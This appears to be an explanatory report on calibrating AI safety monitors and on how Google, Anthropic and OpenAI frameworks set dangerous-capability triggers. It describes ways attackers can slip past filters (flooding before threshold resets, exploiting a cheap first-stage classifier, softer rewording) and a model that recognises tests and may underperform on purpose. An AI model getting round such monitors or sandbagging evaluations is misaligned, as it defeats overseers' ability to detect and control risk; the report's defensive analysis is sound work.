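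The method fails if attacks are common in the sample. If they make up 1% of it, the reset raises the threshold from 2.33 to 2.67, and detection falls from 75% to 63%. At 5%, detection falls to 20%. An attacker might cause this on purpose by flooding the service with crude attacks before the next reset. The operator can't see this from the alarm rate, because the reset holds it at 1% whatever the sample contains. Reviewing a few dozen alarms would reveal the problem. Nearly two in three alarms would be real if attacks made up 1% of traffic, compared with one in 134 if attacks were one in 10,000. The operator can then remove the confirmed attacks and reset the threshold.

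Even a perfect reset controls only false alarms. In the tests described in the last section, the higher threshold usually let more attacks through.

### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, a fixed score keeps its FPR and detection rate. But many classifiers report a probability, which depends on how common threats were in the training data. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, addressed this problem for classifiers whose training data did not reflect the real class shares. The correction works on odds, the probability of a threat divided by the probability of a harmless case:

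corrected odds = original odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose half the conversations in a proxy are threats, and a classifier trained on it gives a new conversation a 90% probability of being a threat, or odds of 9 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 on the proxy but 1 to 9,999 in real use, where one conversation in 10,000 is a threat. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

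If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound when the corrected probability exceeds about 0.1%, and this conversation's is just below that. On the uncorrected scale the threshold is about 91%, which corresponds to the score of 2.27 the cost rule gave earlier.

The correction assumes that the original probabilities were accurate on the proxy and that threats and harmless cases each look the same as they did there. To test this, the operator can add up the corrected probabilities for a batch of conversations and compare the total with the number of threats that reviewers find. If the probabilities add up to 20 and reviewers find two, something other than the base rate has probably changed. The correction doesn't change how the cases are ranked, so it cannot make the alarm better at telling threats from harmless cases.

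The operator still needs to know the new base rate. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate it without labels from real use. With two classes, the method comes down to

base rate = (share of real cases flagged − FPR) / (detection rate − FPR)

where the FPR and the detection rate come from the labelled proxy. If an alarm with an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 75% flags 4.7% of real cases, the estimated base rate is 5%. The classifier can be inaccurate, provided it flags threats and harmless cases at different rates. (With more classes, the equivalent condition is that the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, can be inverted.) *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) adds the condition that every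 class in real use must also appear in the proxy.

The method works poorly when threats are very rare. Suppose the true base rate is one in 10,000, and the FPR is 1% on the proxy but really 1.1%. The formula then gives a base rate of about one in 690, almost 15 times the true rate. If the FPR is really 0.9%, the estimate is negative. Estimating the FPR precisely enough to keep the error in the estimated base rate smaller than the true rate would take about 7 million labelled harmless cases. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns more generally that inverting the confusion matrix can amplify slight errors in it.

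*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares the method of Lipton and colleagues with one that finds the class shares that best explain the classifier's predictions. Earlier work had found that this alternative did worse when applied naively. Neither method is likely to help much when a million conversations produce 75 real alarms and the number of false alarms is uncertain by hundreds.

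A change in the harmless cases can also look like a rise in threats. If harmless scores rise by 0.5 in the invented example, the formula gives a base rate of 3.2%, although the true rate is still one in 10,000. The operator can catch this error by repeating the estimate at other thresholds. The estimates would agree if only the base rate had changed, but here they are 8.9% at a threshold of 1.64 and 0.8% at 3.09. For a conversation filter, having people review a sample of alarms is probably more useful. The confirmed threats give a lower limit on the base rate, and this estimate doesn't depend on the proxy's FPR.

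### Reweighting the calibration cases

Sometimes an operator knows how the mix of cases has changed but cannot collect a new calibration set, perhaps because privacy rules prevent staff from reading conversations. The operator can then reuse the old cases by reweighting them. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each case a weight equal to its frequency in the target distribution divided by its frequency in the calibration set. The operator sets the threshold so that the weighted share of cases above it equals the budget. If the weights are right, this procedure keeps the error rate within budget on average. A textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), applies the same kind of weighting to changes in class shares.

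In the earlier example, network testers' share of harmless conversations grew from one in 200 to one in 50. Each tester's conversation in the old calibration set therefore gets a weight of 4, and every other conversation gets a weight of about 0.98. The filter flagged all the testers' conversations and 0.5% of the rest. The unweighted count gives an FPR of 1%, but the weighted count gives 2.5%, so the operator can see, without collecting new conversations, that the threshold is too low.

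Weighting makes the estimates less precise, because a few cases now stand in for many. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose a test set has 40 crude attacks and 10 careful ones, and the operator learns that real attackers use them in the opposite proportions. To correct for this, the operator gives each crude attack a weight of 0.25 and each careful one a weight of 4. The 50 weighted attacks have an effective sample size of only about 15. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the result as a loss of reliability, since the error rate varies more than it would with the same number of unweighted cases.

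The rule of thumb can be too optimistic at low false-positive rates. If harmless scores rise by 0.5 in the invented example, the formula makes 1,000 old harmless cases equivalent to about 780 new ones. For setting a threshold with a 1% FPR, however, they are equivalent to only about 230, because the highest-scoring cases, which determine the threshold, also have the largest weights. Worst-case guarantees can be too pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group becomes 21 times as common but still makes up only about 1% of the new cases. Any bound that scales with the largest weight treats the whole calibration set as 21 times smaller.

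Reweighting assumes that each kind of case still scores as it did before and that every kind in real use appears in the calibration set. An operator who doesn't know the weights can estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration cases from real ones, but this works only if the two overlap. Fomin's classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. If calibration and real cases were that easy to tell apart, most weights would be close to zero and a few would be enormous. If the effective sample size after reweighting is only a dozen, the operator probably needs new data.

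### Preparing for unknown threats

None of these methods can show how an unfamiliar attack will score. Operators can still choose thresholds that depend less on guessing that score, though these usually cause more false alarms.

Separate thresholds for different groups of users can reduce false alarms. Suppose the harmless conversations of network testers score 1.5 higher than everyone else's. A common threshold of 2.33 flags 20% of them. Giving testers their own threshold of 3.83 reduces this to 1% and lets the operator keep a lower threshold for everyone else. But it also catches only 20% of threats from people in the testers' group, so the operator has to verify who belongs to it. Otherwise, attackers will claim to be testers. A sudden rise in the group's size would be one sign of this.

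An operator can also judge a threshold by the family of attacks it catches least often, because an average can hide a family that is almost always missed. Tehabsim and colleagues reset thresholds on real users' messages for a 5% FPR across 16 pairings of an internal-signal detector and a language model. In 11 of them, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable family, even though its AUROC on that family was 0.85 or more.

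Lowering the threshold is one way to close such a gap, but adding a different detector may do it with fewer extra false alarms. On Llama-3, the detector that measures unpredictable wording caught only 23% of attacks on average with a 5% false-alarm limit, but it caught every attack in the family that MTK had almost entirely missed, even with a 1% limit. Running it at the 1% limit alongside MTK would close the gap and add at most about one percentage point of false alarms.

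The worst-family criterion is noisy when families have few test attacks. If an alarm truly catches 75% of attacks in each of 12 families, and the test has 20 attacks per family, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 60%. The operator should check a surprisingly bad result on new attacks from the same family before moving the threshold.

The families used to set the threshold should also include requests that the protected model would actually answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then set four text classifiers to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts. Llama Guard 3, one of the four, flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. Of the indirect requests that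 Gemma answered, the four classifiers caught between 4% and 55%. Even when allowed to flag 10% of harmless prompts, they missed more than a third of the requests that Gemma refused when blunt but answered in softer wording.

The operator can also add deliberate slack to the threshold, which whole-model alarms depend on heavily, but has to decide which error to guard against because no single threshold can guard against both. In the invented example, the threshold of 2.83 guards against a rise in harmless scores. Keeping detection at 75% if threat scores fall by 1 requires a threshold of 1.33, which flags 9% of harmless cases on the proxy.

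Slack added to prevent false alarms can also fail to prevent them. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that scores replies by the similarity of their text. At the calibrated threshold, the guardrail flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. On legitimate tasks with new templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, the slack that made the threshold stricter also cut detection from 11 of 19 cases to one.

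### Adding stand-in threats when choosing the threshold

A developer who can't get examples of the real threat might add other threats to the calibration data in the hope that they are similar enough. In 2024, Dang and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers. Their monitors tried to reject images that a classifier had labelled wrongly. The threats included unfamiliar objects, blurred or pixelated pictures and images that someone had altered to fool the classifier. For each of 216 combinations of monitor and threat, the researchers chose a threshold on four different sets of data:

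- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and the threat used in the test
- ordinary images and eight other threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats

Thresholds chosen with ordinary images and the actual threat did best. Adding the other eight threats made them worse. Once those eight were in the data, including the actual threat made no significant difference, apparently because the others diluted it.

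For developers who don't know the threat, the results favoured setting the threshold on ordinary images alone, by maximising the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of correct predictions accepted. This beat the best use of the eight other threats on the geometric mean and did not differ significantly from it on F1. In one example that Dang and colleagues examined closely, the varied threats spread out the scores of both correct and incorrect predictions, which made the threshold too low or too high, depending on which statistic they maximised.

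The advice to use ordinary data alone may not apply to a chatbot filter. The ordinary image set already contained examples the monitor should reject, because the classifier gets some ordinary images wrong, but a set of harmless prompts contains no attacks. Dang and colleagues also suggested that threats from a narrower category, closer to the expected one, might work better than a general mixture.

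Even ideal stand-ins can help little when a score ranks cases badly. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* tested thresholds chosen using the correct labels for the test cases, which give better information than any stand-in could. These thresholds raised average detection by only about 0.3 percentage points over thresholds reset on harmless cases alone. Related threats may be more useful for training the classifier itself. When Karne retrained one of the text classifiers on requests in all three wordings, along with harmless requests written the same way, the classifier's detection rate on requests the model answered rose from 24% to 89%.

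### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger classifier

An operator can also use two thresholds instead of one, as Kramár and colleagues did with their probe. Their system treats a prompt that scores below the lower threshold as harmless and one above the upper threshold as an attack. It sends anything in between to a Gemini model, which costs far more to run. When the system sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars overlapped, so the improvement may be due to chance.

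The two classifiers made different mistakes, which is a good reason to expect some improvement. Flash missed 21% of the automatically rewritten attacks and the probe missed 42%. On known jailbreaks, Flash missed 8.7% and the probe 2.4%.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a simpler design at Anthropic. A low-compute first stage treats low-scoring prompts as harmless and passes the rest to a strong classifier. The best first stages cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

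A mismatch affects this design differently. Suppose the first stage in the invented example sends every case scoring above 1.41 to the stronger classifier. These include 8% of harmless cases and 94% of threats. If harmless scores rise by 0.5, the share of harmless cases sent on rises from 8% to 18%. The operator pays for more computing, but users see more false alarms only if the stronger classifier wrongly flags some of the extra cases. If threat scores fall by 1, the first stage dismisses 28% of threats, up from 6%. That is still better than the 63% that a single threshold of 2.33 would miss, provided the second stage catches most of the threats it receives.

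Attackers can exploit the first stage, since a prompt that it confidently dismisses never reaches the stronger second-stage classifier. The Anthropic researchers gave this warning, and their tests used attacks designed against other systems. An operator can look for such attacks by sending a random sample of dismissed prompts to the second-stage classifier. If it flags many of them, the lower threshold is too high.

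Raising an alarm when either of two classifiers flags a request has a less certain benefit. In Karne's tests, the best single classifier missed 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best pair missed 108, but its combined FPR was 1.8%, and the best single classifier missed 116 at that same rate. When the combined FPR was limited to 1%, no pair beat the best single classifier. In most pairs, the two classifiers missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A second detector is therefore most useful when it uses a different signal, as the measure of unpredictable wording did for MTK's worst family.

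### Checking for drift and auditing silent cases

Any correction can go out of date, so operators need to keep checking it. The easiest check is to monitor the alarm rate. A filter with a 1% FPR should raise about 1,000 alarms in a week of 100,000 conversations, and random variation will usually leave the count between 940 and 1,060. A count of 1,500 means something has changed, but operators can't tell from the count alone whether the cause is a change in harmless traffic or an attack.

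Repeating a check makes a false warning more likely. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false warning has a 93% chance of giving at least one over a year. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, part of the documentation for a software package that monitors AI systems, simulates 100 batches of cases with no real drift. Testing each batch separately exceeded the overall limit on false warnings, while a method designed for repeated checks stayed well within it. People labelled 40 of the 160 cases in each simulated batch, and an automatic judge labelled all of them. Combining both kinds of label detected real drift sooner than using the human labels alone. However, the simulated failure rate was 30%, so the results are weak evidence about finding threats that occur once in 10,000 cases.

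Pouget and colleagues designed a check that needs no labels from real use. It estimates a classifier's accuracy on users' data from signals such as the classifier's confidence, then compares the estimate with the accuracy on a labelled test set. The classifier passes only if there is strong evidence that accuracy has dropped by less than a chosen margin. On a set of land-use images, the check detected drops of more than 3% with 100% accuracy. But accuracy is the wrong measure for a rare threat, because an alarm that never sounds is 99.99% accurate if one case in 10,000 is a threat.

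To measure misses, people have to check cases that did not set off the alarm. A random audit can do this, but it has to be very large. The table shows what an audit of 10,000 unflagged cases would probably find in the invented example, with one threat in 10,000 cases and an FPR of 1%.

| True detection rate | Missed threats per million cases | Expected number in the audit | Chance that the audit finds none |
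|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 37% | 63 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 0% | 100 | 1.0 | 36% |

Even if the alarm catches no threats, the audit has more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. If the alarm catches 75% of them, an operator would have to audit about 119,000 unflagged cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed threat. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every threat they read, which is optimistic for well-disguised attacks.

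Audits find more missed threats when the operator concentrates on the cases most likely to contain them. In the example, about 20 of the 25 missed threats per million cases score within one point below the threshold, as do 8% of harmless cases. An audit of 10,000 cases from that band would find about 2.5 missed threats on average, ten times as many as a random audit of the same size. It would not find careful attacks that score far lower, so the operator should choose some cases by other means, such as user reports, flags from a different classifier or the past conversations of accounts banned for misuse.

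## How developers' safety frameworks turn test results into triggers

A developer deciding whether a new model is dangerous has a limited set of tests and no past catastrophes to check them against, whereas the operator of a conversation filter can reset a threshold using last week's traffic. The leading developers have each written a *safety framework*, which sets in advance a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous capability at which they will strengthen their safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats, but setting the thresholds and testing for them can be difficult.

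Google is a useful example because it has published both its rules and several accounts of how it applied them. In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google calls its main capability thresholds *Critical Capability Levels*, or critical levels for short. It defines them for weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research.

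### From a real attack to a test score

For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's researchers started with more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). They split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions. One or two experts per attack then estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

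The critical level is meant to be the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along such a path. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Nobody can measure that directly, so the researchers test four skills that the attacks required: gathering information, building hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden. An outside company helped them develop 50 challenges, 12 of which are hard enough for an experienced professional. The model works as an agent that can run commands and search the web, and it counts as solving a challenge if any attempt succeeds. Google DeepMind compares the results with an *alert threshold*, set somewhat below the critical level as an early warning.

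Each step can introduce a mismatch with the real threat. Past attacks reflect the resources human attackers had, so they may not include one that would have taken thousands of hours of skilled work but that AI could make practical. The experts' estimates of the resources an attack requires could be wrong. A model that does well on separate skills may be unable to combine them in a long operation, in which case the test overstates the danger.

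The test understates the danger if attackers get more out of the model than the testers did, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo in the example from Barnett and Thiergart. Google tries to allow for this by giving the model extra tools and computing power during tests, but it acknowledges that others may put much more effort into bringing out a capability than it does.

Whether a model reaches an alert threshold also depends on how many attempts it gets. Google DeepMind allows between 10 and 200 per challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of the 12 hard challenges on any one attempt. It will typically solve about one of them with 10 attempts at each, five with 50, and ten with 200. Of these three limits, only 200 attempts would typically bring it to an alert threshold of six. Allowing many attempts is reasonable for an early warning, since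 attackers can also try again, but in a well-defended network a few failures may get them detected.

For manipulation, the gap between the test and the harm is much wider. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people online. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not close to the alert threshold. But the critical level concerns systematic changes in belief and behaviour that lead to large-scale harm, and willingness to sign a petition is weak evidence for or against a model's ability to cause such harm.

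A model can also behave differently during a test. *Gemini 4 Argon* is a review by the newsletter writer thezvi of the safety report for a Google model released in autumn 2026. He writes that the model is much more likely than its predecessors to recognise that it is being tested, and he finds mixed evidence on whether this affected the results. If a model does worse on purpose when it recognises a dangerous-capability test, its score will be too low, and giving it more attempts may not fix that.

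### What happens when an alert goes off

Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions, it does so only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To decide, it looks at features such as the model's size and its results on general benchmarks, and it may run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. This preliminary check can also miss versions that need a full assessment. If it picked out 90% of them, and the full assessment caught 90% of those, the two together would catch 81%.

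Google may also skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers, if its internal reviewers judge the remaining risk acceptable.

Google may base the alert threshold on test results, expert opinion and other information, so it need not be a number. When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually including stronger safeguards. But if Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Google can also test more often or adjust the threshold if fast progress has made the safety margin too small.

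Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level if it first judges that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The reviewers need a *safety case*, a structured argument that the safeguards have done this. They may also consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. If two developers both reasoned this way, each could use the other's release to justify relaxing its own standards.

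Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, put the rule more simply in an interview for Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), saying that the company would not launch a model if it were reaching a critical level and the company lacked appropriate safeguards. The difficult judgements are whether the model has reached that level and which safeguards are appropriate.

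Version 3.1 also introduced *Tracked Capability Levels*, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. One applies to weapons and another to a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. Google uses its early warning tests to judge how close a model is to a tracked level, but it defines alert thresholds only for critical levels.

The level for evading oversight used to be a critical one. In November 2025, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro against "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", which it defined in almost the same words as the new tracked level. A second, higher level covered models that might undermine human control even when people monitored their outputs, and version 3.1 has no equivalent. The new label suggests a less serious level, but the required response is more definite. Google DeepMind had considered the older approach exploratory and had not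 tied it to explicit rules for accepting risk. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches the tracked level must undergo periodic risk assessments, including of high-risk uses inside the company.

### Solving 11 of 12 challenges, then none of 13

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to trigger Google's cyber alert, in 2025. The alert was still on for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 and the Gemini 2.5 models 6. The difference between 4 and 6 may come from changes to the challenges or to the number of attempts. Google DeepMind had made a few of the challenges more realistic, and therefore harder, earlier in 2025.

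Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 by finding an unintended shortcut. Experts read the transcripts and concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, so Google DeepMind counted them. Without them the score would have been 9, still well above the earlier models' scores.

With 11 of 12 challenges solved, the benchmark could measure little further progress. Google DeepMind had expected this and had worked with the same outside company on a second version. Its 13 challenges simulate whole attacks, in which the model might have to explore a system, exploit a weakness, map the network and then exploit another weakness. Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and kept its safeguards in place.

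There is a good argument for using the two versions together, like the two stages of a conversation filter. The harder challenges are also closer to the real threat, because an attacker has to get through every stage of an operation.

But a model that scores zero might still be able to solve up to 21% of challenges of this kind, by the same arithmetic as for small sets of threats. The score also doesn't reflect partial success. A model that gets through three of four stages scores the same as one that fails at the start, although the first would be far more useful to an attacker who could handle the fourth.

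This matters because the critical level depends on how much a model helps people. Suppose a model can do the work that accounts for 90% of an attack's cost, at negligible expense, but always fails at the last stage. A skilled attacker who takes over at that point can carry out the attack for a tenth of the original cost, yet the model would still score zero out of 13. Under the definition Google DeepMind used until September 2025, a tenfold cut in the cost of a high-impact attack was enough to reach the critical level.

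Google DeepMind had recognised a similar problem with an older set of hacking tests, where low scores could not rule out a dangerous level of assistance because the model might help people with phases of an attack that the tests did not cover. The company also had an outside evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, which found that the model worked faster than people on some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity experts made the final decision. The zero supports their conclusion, but the number of stages completed and the time the model saved a skilled person would have been better evidence.

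The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document. By then, at least four models had triggered the alert. That isn't a failure, since an early warning is supposed to come early, and Google responded by testing more often and adding safeguards. But an alert that every new model triggers can't distinguish one from the next, which requires the harder challenges and experts to interpret them.

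### The biological alert that switched off

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered Google's alert for weapons of mass destruction in August 2025, mainly because of expert opinion. Google DeepMind had eight internal and seven external specialists work through specific attack scenarios with the model, then estimate how much it would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model was substantially more helpful than searching the web for some parts of an attack.

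Google DeepMind could not say whether the model had reached the critical level, so it released the model with extra safeguards. These included blocking dangerous answers, monitoring use and disabling the accounts of people who seriously misused it. After later analysis, the company concluded that the model had not reached that level.

In September 2025, about seven weeks after Deep Think's release, Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework. Gemini 3 Pro followed in November, and this time the alert did not go off. The company said the updated framework was better calibrated to real-world harm.

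| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the critical level | Significant help that substantially increases a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties | Help to low- or medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Multiple-choice tests | Higher scores than earlier Gemini models | Significantly higher than Deep Think on a set of laboratory questions, no significant change on virology |
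| Expert red-teaming | Substantial help with some parts of an attack | Minimal help, mostly by saving time |
| Alert threshold | Reached | Not reached |
| Extra safeguards | Added | Kept |

Gemini 3 Pro scored at least as high as Deep Think on the multiple-choice tests, so a loss of knowledge can't explain why the alert switched off. But the experts' findings did change. Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training but was of little use to people with less training and sometimes hindered them. Deep Think's extra reasoning may have made it better at helping with a complicated plan, even without more knowledge.

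Because the model and the framework both changed, the two results don't show how much each change contributed. The company could have separated the two effects by judging both models under both versions of the framework. If Gemini 3 Pro had also stayed below the old alert threshold, the revision would have made no difference to its result. If it had reached the old threshold but not the new one, the revision would have been the reason there was no alert.

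### Is it legitimate to revise a threshold after it goes off?

One reason to revise alert thresholds is that developers set the first ones with very little evidence about what a score meant. Google DeepMind describes model tests as highly uncertain proxies for real harm, especially where an attacker needs practical laboratory skills that are hard to put into words. Multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that an attacker would need, but that knowledge is not enough for an attack. If a closer investigation shows that a model is well short of the critical level, keeping the old alert threshold would mean ignoring the best evidence available. Google DeepMind (2025) said that version 3.0 of its framework used lessons from applying the earlier versions.

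The company also kept its biological safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro after the alert switched off, so the revision did not immediately reduce protection for that model's users. It published the new framework two months before the Gemini 3 Pro report, which is better than announcing a new threshold and a result below it on the same day.

Part of the case against revising is that the developer rewrote the definition of danger after an alert went off, and a model with equal or better test scores then passed. Levis and colleagues showed that choosing a cut-off after seeing the results can make a medical test look better than it is, even when the researchers have no stake in the answer. A developer does have a stake, because safeguards cost money and can delay a release. Even an honest correction will look convenient to outsiders who can't see the evidence for it.

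The new definitions are also harder to check. Google DeepMind had defined the cyber level by a tenfold reduction in costs, and had given a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The definitions it used for Gemini 3 Pro include neither number. For cyberattacks and weapons, the company now asks whether a model would add expected harm on a severe scale. Answering that requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do.

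The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that a threshold based on the likelihood and severity of harm measures risk directly but is hard to apply reliably, because future risks are uncertain. Google's newer definition is therefore closer to what people care about but leaves more room for disagreement about whether a model has met it. Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from these weapons highly uncertain.

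Developers also have more reason to re-examine an alarm that goes off than one that doesn't, which can increase the number of dangerous models they miss. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and the alarm goes off for 8 of the dangerous models and 9 of the others. Reviewers re-examine only those 17 and are right 90% of the time. They will correctly clear about 8 of the 9 false alarms, but they will also wrongly clear about one of the 8 dangerous models. The number of missed dangerous models rises from 2 to about 3. Even perfect reviewers couldn't find the 2 that the alarm missed, because they never look at them.

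Developers could reduce this bias by examining some models that score just below an alert threshold as closely as those that score above it. They could also apply both the old and new thresholds to at least one model and publish both results, with the reasons for any difference.

Google's case on cyberattacks is stronger than its case on biological weapons. On cyberattacks, the company left the alert on, published the scores from both sets of challenges and explained why it considered the second set more realistic. Readers can see most of the evidence, so they can disagree with the conclusion. On biological weapons, the definition and the experts' opinion changed at the same time, and the company withheld details of the attack scenarios to prevent misuse. That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders have to take the recalibration largely on trust.

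The tracked level for weapons in version 3.1 partly answers the criticism, because a model can now trigger a response before it reaches the critical level. The tracked level applies to models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. But the definition contains no number, and deciding what counts as "material" or "significant" requires the same kind of judgement. The commentator frontierrisk notes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that this was the only version the company released without a press announcement.

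### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Deep Think's extra safeguards were an example of a *precautionary designation*. If Google DeepMind cannot rule out from the evidence that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model and applies safeguards as if it had. This shifts the burden of proof, because uncertainty about the tests leads to more protection instead of less.

The approach suits an alarm for rare catastrophes. By the rule for choosing a threshold, if leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 20 times as bad as protecting a harmless one unnecessarily, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5%. The company later decided that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, but that doesn't make the precaution a mistake, because a rule like this will produce many false alarms even when it works as intended.

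The phrase "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning, which weakens the frameworks that rely on it. One expert might use it for any chance above 1% and another only for a chance above 30%. Nobody can prove that a capability is absent, so a developer who took the phrase literally would apply the strictest safeguards to every model. In practice, someone decides how much doubt is enough to trigger them, and the frameworks would be easier to check if developers stated that threshold as a number.

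Anthropic made a similar decision in 2025. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company released the model with its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that calls for them. Its tests included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, questions about virology, and attempts to evade companies' screening for orders of dangerous DNA. Some of these tests produce numbers, but the decision depended on whether the results could rule out that level of help.

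OpenAI went further when it placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, because it based that decision on a belief about what the model can do. This belief is also a judgement, but it is easier to challenge than a statement of doubt because outsiders with access to the model could test it.

Google's most recent decisions were based on uncertainty about whether a model was nearing a threshold. King told Axios in July 2026 that no Google model had yet reached a critical level for biology. In its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by thezvi, the company said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for evading oversight. It had added safeguards in response.

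The word "approaching" makes this harder to interpret. The alert threshold is supposed to show that a model is approaching a critical level, while the precautionary label is for a model that may already have reached it. A statement that combines the two could describe a model some distance below the level or one that has nearly reached it. The difference matters because the framework requires a safety case only for models that have reached a critical level. thezvi also found the report's presentation of its thresholds confusing.

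An alert threshold that assumes months between models will also give much less warning if the next one arrives in two weeks. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after Argon became widely available. Google claimed the model had state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities and gave it first to a select group of security experts. Restricting access this way gives defenders a head start and limits the damage if the tests have underestimated the model.

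### Which triggers are numbers and which are judgements

Few of these triggers are as automatic as the threshold of a conversation filter. Most combine several test results with an expert's interpretation.

| Trigger | Main evidence | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber alert | Hacking challenges solved | Mostly a score |
| Google, cyber critical level | Harder challenges, transcripts and outside tests | Expert judgement |
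| Google, weapons alert for Deep Think | Red-teaming by 15 experts | Expert judgement |
| Google, alert for automating AI research | Average score on research tasks | Mostly a score |
| Google, critical level for accelerating AI research | Whether AI progress has sped up substantially | Judgement about past events |
| Anthropic, safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | More than ten tests related to biological weapons | Judgement that danger could not be ruled out |
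| OpenAI, Critical level for Astra | The model's ability to find and exploit unknown security holes | Judgement about a capability |

A numerical trigger can't be more informative than the test it is based on. To test whether Deep Think could automate AI research, Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research problems that each take a person several hours. It left out the two that required internet access. Deep Think averaged 0.96, where 1 corresponds to a strong human solution, yet Google DeepMind reported that this was below the alert threshold. If the threshold applies to that average, it must be higher than 0.96.

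A high threshold is defensible here because the tasks are much simpler than real research. Google DeepMind points out that the tasks' designers limited the context and preparation a researcher would need. But a reader who saw only the 0.96, without the threshold and the reasons for it, might think the model could nearly replace a researcher.

For this risk, Google can also measure the effect directly. It argues that no outsider is likely to put much more effort into using its models for AI research than it does itself, so it can check whether its own research has sped up. This avoids many of the problems of a proxy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, and found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, though people remained involved.

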